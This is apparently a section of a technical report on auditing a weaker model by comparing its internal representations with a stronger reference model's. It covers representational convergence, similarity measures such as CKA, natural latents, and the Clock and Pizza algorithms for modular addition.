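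Low overlap between circuits can be misleading too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using either common or rare tokens. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also returned different circuits, because some connections could replace one another and small differences changed which ones the search method selected. So if a target's circuit looks different from the reference's, an auditor should first measure how much the reference's own circuit varies between searches.

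### Choosing inputs that separate the cues

Overlap is most informative on inputs where the intended cue and competing cues are in different places and point to different answers. In the film-review example, an auditor could put the name of the "positive" actor into negative reviews. A classifier that relies on the name should give the name a high score and answer "positive". If the reference and the target both highlight the words of criticism and answer "negative", they probably don't share that shortcut.

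Makou and colleagues used a similar design to check that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six models, removing components confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different groups of them. The circuits for the two rules then differed both in their parts and in what they could do.

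Cues are harder to separate when they occupy the same part of the input. An animal's shape and the texture of its fur cover much the same pixels, so a model that relies on shape and one that relies on texture could have nearly identical maps. Auditors then have to change one cue while keeping the other fixed, and compare how the models' answers change.

The comparison should also keep the signs of the scores. In the example with a and b, given the input (+1, −1), the averaging model outputs 0, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The multiplying model outputs −1, with scores of −0.5 and −0.5. An overlap based only on the size of the scores would still be perfect, because all four scores have size 0.5.

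## Do capable models arrive at the same internal structure?

All four measures are more useful if good targets resemble the reference more often than bad ones do. That would follow if training led every capable model to the same internal structure while weak models went wrong in different ways. Capable models' representations increasingly match in which inputs they place closest together. Researchers still dispute whether the distances between inputs also match, and the theorems that guarantee similar representations require conditions that a weaker target usually doesn't meet.

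### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models are supposedly recovering the world that casts them.

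Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues add the claim that this shared representation reflects the world. Without that claim, a match with a stronger model would show only that the weaker model resembles other successful models.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well enough for all of them. Larger models can compute a wider range of functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which keeps large models from settling on different, complicated ones. Training for a single narrow task removes the first cause, and Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may rely on shortcuts detached from reality.

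They also prove that models converge in an idealised world. It consists of a sequence of distinct events, and each type of data, such as images or text, gives every event exactly one label of its own. The models are contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. After ideal training, the dot product of a learner's representations f of two observations a and b is

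f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, they coincide five times as often as independent events would, and the dot product is log 5 plus the constant. Relabelling the events doesn't change these probabilities. A learner trained on images and one trained on text therefore agree on the distance between every pair of events.

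Real data don't satisfy the one-label assumption. A caption omits most of a picture, and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The learners also learn the same patterns of co-occurrence from their data, including any biases in it. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reproduce those biases more accurately rather than remove them.

### Does similarity go with competence?

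Huh and colleagues measured similarity between models by mutual nearest neighbours, which is the overlap between the ten inputs each model places closest to a given input. They had first tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend. Among 78 image models, those that solved more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were. Using a strong model as a yardstick depends on this pattern, but some of the variety among weak models may reflect their training data, because the set included 60 small networks trained on many different datasets, some of them synthetic.

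The researchers then compared language models with image models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image models' arrangement of the pictures. Language models more similar to DINOv2, one of the image models, also scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HellaSwag scores rose linearly with similarity, while GSM8K scores stayed low at first and then climbed sharply. In effect, DINOv2 worked as a yardstick for models trained only on text, but larger language models tend to do better on benchmarks anyway, and the comparison doesn't show whether similarity to DINOv2 predicts anything beyond what size predicts.

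The highest similarity between a language model and an image model was 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that similarity still rises with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that an image model and a language model remain far less similar than two models of the same kind.

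Li and colleagues worked in a situation closer to an auditor's. They chose the strongest and most stable planner among the world models described earlier as their reference, then measured how six others changed during training. Two models built on other vision transformers moved towards the reference in most environments, while the one built on ResNet, an older design, stayed far from it.

Similarity to the reference did not reliably predict how well these models planned. In a task that involved pushing an object, the three most similar models succeeded in 88–90% of attempts, while the ResNet model succeeded in 26%. But in a maze, the same three succeeded in only 72–74% of attempts, less often than the ResNet model (76%) and the other two (88% and 100%).

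### Neighbours, distances and the dispute of 2026

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that there is still no consensus on what representations converge to. When Gröger and colleagues earlier corrected for chance, the trend in neighbour overlap stayed almost intact, but much of the trend in CKA disappeared. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, not on overall geometry.

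*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

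Across 204 pairs of language and image models, this overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, even after correction for chance. You and colleagues then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link the weight

weight = exp(−|log(distance in model A / distance in model B)| / τ)

after rescaling each model's distances. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. The second column below gives the weight of a link whose two distances differ by 10%.

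| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, because a smaller τ lowers every weight. The trend with model size also flattened for both measures, which is better evidence. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

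In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both conclusions. They point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their data, about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly repeats what nearest neighbours already show. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but the researchers couldn't establish that this agreement rises with model size.

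They object to Gröger and colleagues' correction itself. CKA's chance score depends on how many independent directions a layer's activations vary along. When researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, the layers with the highest chance score set the threshold, even if other layers match better. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.70 with a threshold of 0.50. The corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.40, so the correction turns a rising trend into a falling one.

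Shi and colleagues found such changes in real models. The table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and language model size.

| Model family | Best-layer CKA | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families. However, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which is fair, but it isn't evidence that models converge globally. The results also depended on how the activations were prepared. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations, and when Shi and colleagues skipped that step for BLOOMZ halfway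 through the model, the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues re-examined *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which reported that the overlap between image and language models collapses on large test sets. In their own test, the median overlap of ten neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. With more images, each image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so the test requires finer agreement. But the overlap expected by chance fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. Pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed kept almost the same overlap throughout. An auditor can therefore compare scores from test sets of different sizes only by keeping the number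 of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs.

Murphy and Brostow provide some evidence that models share geometry. They found that word directions from language models approximately match the directions that make image classifiers predict particular classes, after a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged. But models could share directions for producing outputs and still arrange their inputs differently.

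### When the same outputs require the same representations

A different approach is to ask whether two models could succeed equally well without having similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that choose an output y for an input x with probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the model's final representation of the input, and g(y) is a vector for each possible output. Standard language models and classifiers have this form. Earlier work had proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, an invertible linear map connects their final representations. The proof assumes "diversity", meaning that the f and g vectors vary in every direction of the space. Language models can easily meet this condition because they have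 far more possible tokens than dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens).

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can produce nearly equal probabilities even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's final representations into the other's. They measured the difference between the probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure closely related to the training loss, and showed that such pairs of models exist however small the divergence is.

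Suppose two classifiers see a photograph of a cat. One gives cat 99.98%, dog 0.019% and truck 0.001%, while the other swaps the figures for dog and truck. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, because both models put nearly all the probability on cat. But the first model represents cats as more like dogs than trucks, and the second does the reverse. As models become more confident, such differences affect the divergence less, even though the models can still arrange the classes quite differently. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in real image classifiers, some of which had dissimilar representations despite similar accuracy.

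They propose a stricter distance that compares log probabilities, so unlikely outputs count too. In the example, the two models' log probabilities for dog differ by 2.9, which is a large gap. If two models are within ε of each other on this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit is 2,000ε, so the guarantee is weak unless the models agree extremely closely.

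Even if two models' representations matched perfectly up to an invertible linear map, their CKA score could be low, because such a map can stretch some directions more than others. In the four-input example, (a, b) and (a, 3b) both differ from the reference's (3a, b) only by such a map, but they scored 0.78 and 0.22. The theorem also covers only the final representation, so earlier layers may differ in other ways.

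Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied hidden representations in networks simple enough to solve exactly. These networks multiply the input by one weight matrix to get the hidden representation, then by a second to get the output. Multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse changes the hidden representation but leaves the outputs the same. Braun and colleagues constructed a network that placed items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of them formed the shape of an elephant.

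The representation becomes unique, apart from rotations and reflections, if the network also minimises either the sum of the squared weights in both tables or the squared hidden activations plus the squared weights in the second table. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can multiply its input by 4 using weights of 1,000 and 0.004 as well as 2 and 2, but the sum of the squared weights is lowest when both are 2 or both are −2.

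Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks toward the same internal structure. Shi and colleagues tested it on small linear networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. Without the penalty, none of 48 pairs of training runs met their standards for CKA, distances or neighbours, however large the training set. With it, pairs agreed reliably once the training set reached 4,096 examples. In more realistic image networks, weight decay again produced consistent distances. But at the larger of two training-set sizes, all 96 pairs trained without it also agreed on neighbours, which the researchers had not predicted.

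Models can perform well without arriving at the same internal structure. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the representation must reflect the task if the network is to resist noise in its weights, but not if it only needs to have low error on new data or resist noisy inputs. Their simulations suggest that this also holds in nonlinear networks.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes convergence more to the world than to training. John Wentworth, who proposed it, observes that most details of an object don't matter far away from it. An abstraction summarises the details that do. He hypothesises that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at approximately the same ones.

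Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind can be certain that another has its concept in some form. Alice and Bob both model two observable things, X₁ and X₂, which could be two parts of an image. Each uses a latent variable, a quantity that they don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
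- **Mediation:** given the value of either agent's latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Alice's latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose agreement and mediation hold. Then Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if her latent is also redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

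The result holds because anything that X₁ and X₂ each determine is information they share. Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's latent follows from any latent Bob could choose, it must follow from X₁ and from X₂ separately. Bob could choose X₁ because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't add information about it, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason.

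The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a natural latent. We can work it out from any large region of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one region doesn't help us predict those of a distant one. The bias of a die explains everything that its rolls have in common, but it isn't a natural latent for individual rolls because nobody can work it out from a single roll.

If Alice is the reference and Bob is the target, the theorem would guarantee that the target contains the reference's concept. It wouldn't guarantee that the target uses the concept, or that a linear probe could find it, because the function connecting the two latents can be arbitrarily complicated. A variable can also be natural but irrelevant to the task. For example, a scanner's characteristic grain might be recoverable from every part of an X-ray.

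Requiring redundancy also excludes many of the features that decide an answer. In "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the word "not" occurs once, and no other part of the sentence reveals it. Whether the sum of four values is odd or even is also excluded, because no single value determines it. The theorem does not guarantee that a target has such features, and CKA also tends to miss them.

### Which conditions an auditor can check

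| Condition | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Nearly equal log probabilities | Compare the models' full output distributions, including unlikely outputs |
| Diversity | Count the independent directions in the final activations and in the output vectors |
| Small weights | Look up the weight decay used in training, or add small random noise to the weights and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Redundancy | Test whether different parts of the input each predict the reference's variable |
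| Mediation | Test whether one part of the input still helps to predict another when the variable is known |

An auditor with access to both models can check the first two conditions directly, provided the models have the same set of possible outputs. The log-probability condition is the most likely to fail, because the target is weaker than the reference and so makes different predictions. Small differences may matter for natural latents too. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for slight failures of mediation and redundancy, but a comment in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorem isn't always robust when the two agents only approximately agree on the observables.

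If the auditor compares the two models only on inputs where their output distributions are close enough for Nielsen and colleagues' guarantee to apply, the models' final representations have to match. That match adds nothing to what the outputs already showed, and it would occur even if the models shared the same mistakes. A comparison of internals can provide new evidence only where similar outputs don't force the representations to match, such as in earlier layers.

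The weight condition is easy to look up for open models with published training settings, but outside auditors of other models may have to rely on the noise test. Passing that test suggests that a network's representation is less arbitrary than it might otherwise be, though the exact result applies only to the simple networks that Braun and colleagues solved.

Redundancy is fairly easy to test. For a variable such as a document's topic, an auditor can split each document in two and train a separate predictor on each half. If both predict the reference's variable almost perfectly, the variable is close to redundant for that split. Mediation is much harder to test, because two halves of a document can be related in countless ways. A test can find a connection that the variable doesn't explain, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none.

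## Is the stronger model's structure the right one, or the only right one?

Even if capable models converge, a stronger model is a good yardstick only if its internals are well organised, and a model can give perfect answers with badly organised internals. A task can also have several good solutions. A weaker model may therefore score badly because it is better organised than the stronger one, or because it solves the task another way.

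### Perfect output from disorganised internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can draw any neuron's activations as a picture in the same way.

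The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, visitors picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that generated them. The site set no target, and left-right symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture but random starting weights. They trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Its image looks identical to the original.

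The two networks are very different internally. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular and become symmetric only at the output layer.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, every weight they tried distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast when they moved many weights at once in random directions, and in networks that drew a butterfly and an apple.

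Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate pieces of the network handle what should be a single concept, and "entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such internals. If so, a highly capable model may still be a poor reference. No test of outputs could distinguish the two skull networks, and an auditor who used the trained one as the reference would probably give the bred one a poor score.

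By this report's definition, both networks have the right structure while their weights stay fixed, because both are correct on every input. The difference between them matters when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained both kinds of network to change part of a picture and then change it back, 30 times. In one test they trained only on a patch of the skull while its mouth opened and closed, and measured the damage to the rest of the face. The bred network kept the face intact, while the trained network's face gradually broke up, even though the researchers had searched for the settings that made such networks forget least. Both kinds of network forgot a great deal when the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, so good organisation helps only with changes that suit it.

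Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks so that the distances between inputs in their activations matched those in the bred network's. The new networks forgot less than ordinary trained networks but more than the bred ones. Matching a well-organised reference can evidently bring some of the benefits of its organisation.

### How far does this extend to large models?

The skull experiment is biased toward the bred networks. Picbreeder altered networks at random and visitors kept the variants they liked, so the bred networks had already passed many rounds of selection similar to the researchers' weight test. Gradient descent involved no such selection. Training on a single picture also does little to make a network learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on trillions of skulls might learn this, and that the architecture of large models may already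 reduce the problem.

Their evidence from language models is much thinner. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Its arithmetic may have become unified, or it may have seen enough examples to cover the gaps, and we can't tell which from its answers. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. These models are now old, and Kumar and colleagues expect developers to be able to fix any particular error of this kind.

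Gradient descent doesn't inevitably produce fracture either. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress the activations of another, which was trained both to do its task and to make those activations easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular internals. On division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, the method cut the training needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12, compared with weight decay alone. But regular internals can still be wrong, because a shortcut such as the planted actor's name is among the easiest features to compress.

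Researchers also disagree about whether fracture is a fault. Kumar and colleagues cite Claude's two-pathway method of adding 36 and 59 as an example of heuristics used in place of a proper algorithm, whereas Queloz and Beckmann count it as understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the middle position that a model's internal successes can be real without forming a small set of general rules. An auditor who agrees with Kumar and colleagues would mark a model down for relying on a collection of separate methods even when they work, while one who agrees with Queloz and Beckmann would check whether each method is sound.

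### Do concepts become clearer as models get stronger?

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, had a more hopeful conjecture. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed in the comments that the description was accurate. In his view, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts would become clearer. Beyond that point they would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

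If Olah is right, a stronger model is most useful as a yardstick when it is near the human level and the target's concepts are still confused. A mismatch would then often mean that the target has a muddled version of a concept that people can recognise in the reference. If the reference is far beyond the human level, a mismatch might mean only that the target lacks an alien concept, and people would struggle to judge whether it needs that concept. Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any person, had concepts that human players lack but could learn with effort. He expected useful concepts to take more and more effort to understand as models became more capable.

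The main evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, seemed easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, thought this evidence was weak because nobody yet understood how the networks built these apparently human concepts. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people's concepts are familiar to other people, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring.

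In a later online discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah had found for small image models. Olah replied that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still saw a rough trend among image models, in which a digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and AlexNet and then InceptionV1 are progressively easier.

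But he listed other possible causes. Small models may overfit, or the trend may be limited to vision models. Weaker models may also rely more on superposition, storing more features than they have neurons, so that each neuron responds to several unrelated things. He suspected that superposition was the main difficulty in language models. A commenter cited a study in which people tried to interpret parts of nine image models, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

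The conjecture is therefore a weak reason to trust a stronger model as the reference. It is also about how clear a model's concepts are, and even a perfectly clear concept can be the wrong one to use.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The other doubt is whether there is only one right structure. Lehman and Stanley give a simple case in which two functions fit the data equally well. Between −1 and 1, the function |x| (x without its sign) is identical to a zigzag wave that repeats every two units. A network could represent either one in an orderly way and fit every example from that range. At x = 2, however, |x| is 2 and the zigzag is 0. If the reference has learned one function and the target the other, the mismatch is real, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

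Two models can also use different methods that are both correct on every input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Many of the networks place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59. The whole number k sets the order of the numbers around the circle.

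Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found one way to use such a circle, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at the angle w(a + b), using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the sum.

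The other method, the Pizza, never multiplies the coordinates:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which is cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Use absolute values to work out which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. This gives each answer c a score of about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

A clock face shows why the line is enough. On it, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is near the rim, in the direction halfway between them. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is closer to the centre, in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add to 1.

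The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three got them all right.

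Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because the Pizza method's score for the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. For each circle in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

To find out what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza, the researchers varied how freely it could use attention. At an attention rate of 0, every token received the same fixed weight. At a rate of 1, the network worked like a standard transformer. High rates led to the Clock, probably because attention can multiply, and low rates led to the Pizza, whose absolute values are easy for the network's other layers to compute. Wider networks switched at a higher rate, so at some settings a narrow network learns the Clock and a wide one learns the Pizza from the same data. An auditor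 who used the wide network as the reference would find that the narrow one uses a different method, even though nothing is wrong with it.

Clock and Pizza are two of several possibilities. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles at all, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm in different ways. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

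Each circle gives the networks only an approximate clue to the answer, because 59 is prime and the problem can't be split into exact remainders. A neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that fits the clues from all the circles. The theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks matched this prediction. When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to use circles that gave exact remainders.

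McCracken and colleagues draw an analogy with breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points. One programmer might implement it with a linked list and another with a queue. The compiled code would look quite different, but the algorithm would be the same.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the two kinds of network don't differ much even in detail. They examined the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the first layer after attention, the neurons for a given circle formed nearly the same flat disc in the Clock network as in the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side without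 adding or averaging them first, formed a torus (a doughnut shape) instead of a disc.

Whether the networks match depends on the level at which we describe them:

| What we compare | Do Clock and Pizza networks match? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes |
| General strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of first-layer activations | Very nearly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
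| Effect of the distance between a and b on the right answer's score | Not in Zhong and colleagues' two main examples |
| Which circles they use | Sometimes, whichever method they use |

No level of description is right for every purpose. All accurate networks match at the level of answers, so a match there isn't evidence about their internals. McCracken and colleagues' description is more informative because it makes predictions that a memorised table of sums would not satisfy. But it leaves out a difference between the Pizza and Clock networks that could matter if a network lost some of its circles. When that happened, the Pizza network failed on particular pairs of numbers and the Clock network didn't.

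### How a right model can get a low score

Using CKA doesn't ensure a sensible level of description. Suppose two networks each use the Clock method with three equally large circles, and we compare how they represent the 59 numbers before adding them. The waves for different circles are uncorrelated, so linear CKA equals the share of circles the networks have in common.

| Pair of networks | CKA |
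|---|---|
| Two Clock networks with no circles in common | 0 |
| Two Clock networks with one circle in common | 0.33 |
| A Clock and a Pizza network with all three circles in common | 1 |

So the score can be 0 for two networks that use the same method and 1 for two that use different methods. Linear stitching can't match the first pair either, because no linear map turns one of these circles into another. An auditor would have to recognise that both networks use circles, which takes some understanding of how each works.

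A target can also lose marks because the reference keeps details that the task doesn't need. The torus and the disc are a good example. For a single circle, the torus keeps the positions of a and b separately, as four coordinates. The disc keeps only their sum, as two:

torus = (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

disc = (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

The CKA between these two representations over all pairs of numbers is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With 59 numbers, the disc loses only the order of a and b, which never affects their sum. If the reference had the torus and the target had the disc, the target would therefore score 0.71 even though it had all the information needed to compute the sum. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc by adding the coordinates in pairs, but no map can recover the order from the disc. An auditor who fits maps in both directions would see that the reference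 has extra information, but not whether that information matters.

In medicine or law, the stronger model might represent a detail that looks irrelevant but decides a rare case, or one that really is irrelevant, such as grain from a scanner. A weaker model that lacks the detail gets the same low score either way. An auditor therefore can't treat every difference from the stronger model as a defect, just as they can't with differences in attributions, which often disagree between equally accurate models.

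### What is a shared representation about?

Even if the two models agreed perfectly, a philosophical problem would remain. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that convergence between models doesn't by itself show what their representations are about. They are mainly criticizing Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in bad light. We want to call the second case a mistake. But if the state is about whatever causes it, it is about "a dog or a horse in bad light", and it is never mistaken. Even when a dog is present, the state also correlates with the light reflected from the dog and with the image on the retina, and we can't tell from correlation which of these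 it represents.

Measures such as CKA compare patterns of correlation, so they can't determine what a shared state means. If two models respond in the same way to dogs and to badly lit horses, they will match perfectly whether the state means "dog" or something broader. With Laubrock's statements about cities, for example, a match between two models couldn't show whether the probe's direction tracked truth, but testing it on negated statements could.

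One family of answers, teleosemantics, holds that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. In its classical form, evolution supplies the function, which seems to exclude AI models. The philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises a similar problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, with all the right internal parts but no history. Nicholas Shea replies that such a creature would acquire representations as it learned from its successes and failures. Landau and Keren think a similar account could apply to language models.

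On this view, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. Two models could therefore have identical activations at one layer and still represent different things there, if their later layers used those activations differently.

The objection is compatible with a more modest version of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, in which models converge on similar statistical summaries of their data. The reference can also still be useful. If researchers have learned what a state does in the reference by tracing how it contributes to the model's successes and failures, they have a specific hypothesis about the matching state in the target, though they still have to test it there.

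## How do two models come to share a flaw?

Two models can share a flaw because they learned from the same data, favour the same simple cues, or have the same architecture or base model. One may also have learned from the other. In that case training directly produces the agreement, so it isn't independent evidence that either model is right.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models give the same wrong answer. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (12,032 questions) and HELM (14,042). It counts only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway.

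| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

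The last three rows come from regressions that hold the other recorded factors fixed. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero, but models that matched human ratings more closely again had more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure.

A reference and a target usually differ in accuracy, which makes them slightly less likely to share errors. By the same regressions, if one model is a standard deviation above average in accuracy and the other a standard deviation below, they agree on wrong answers about 2 or 3 percentage points less often than an average pair, but still far more often than if they picked at random.

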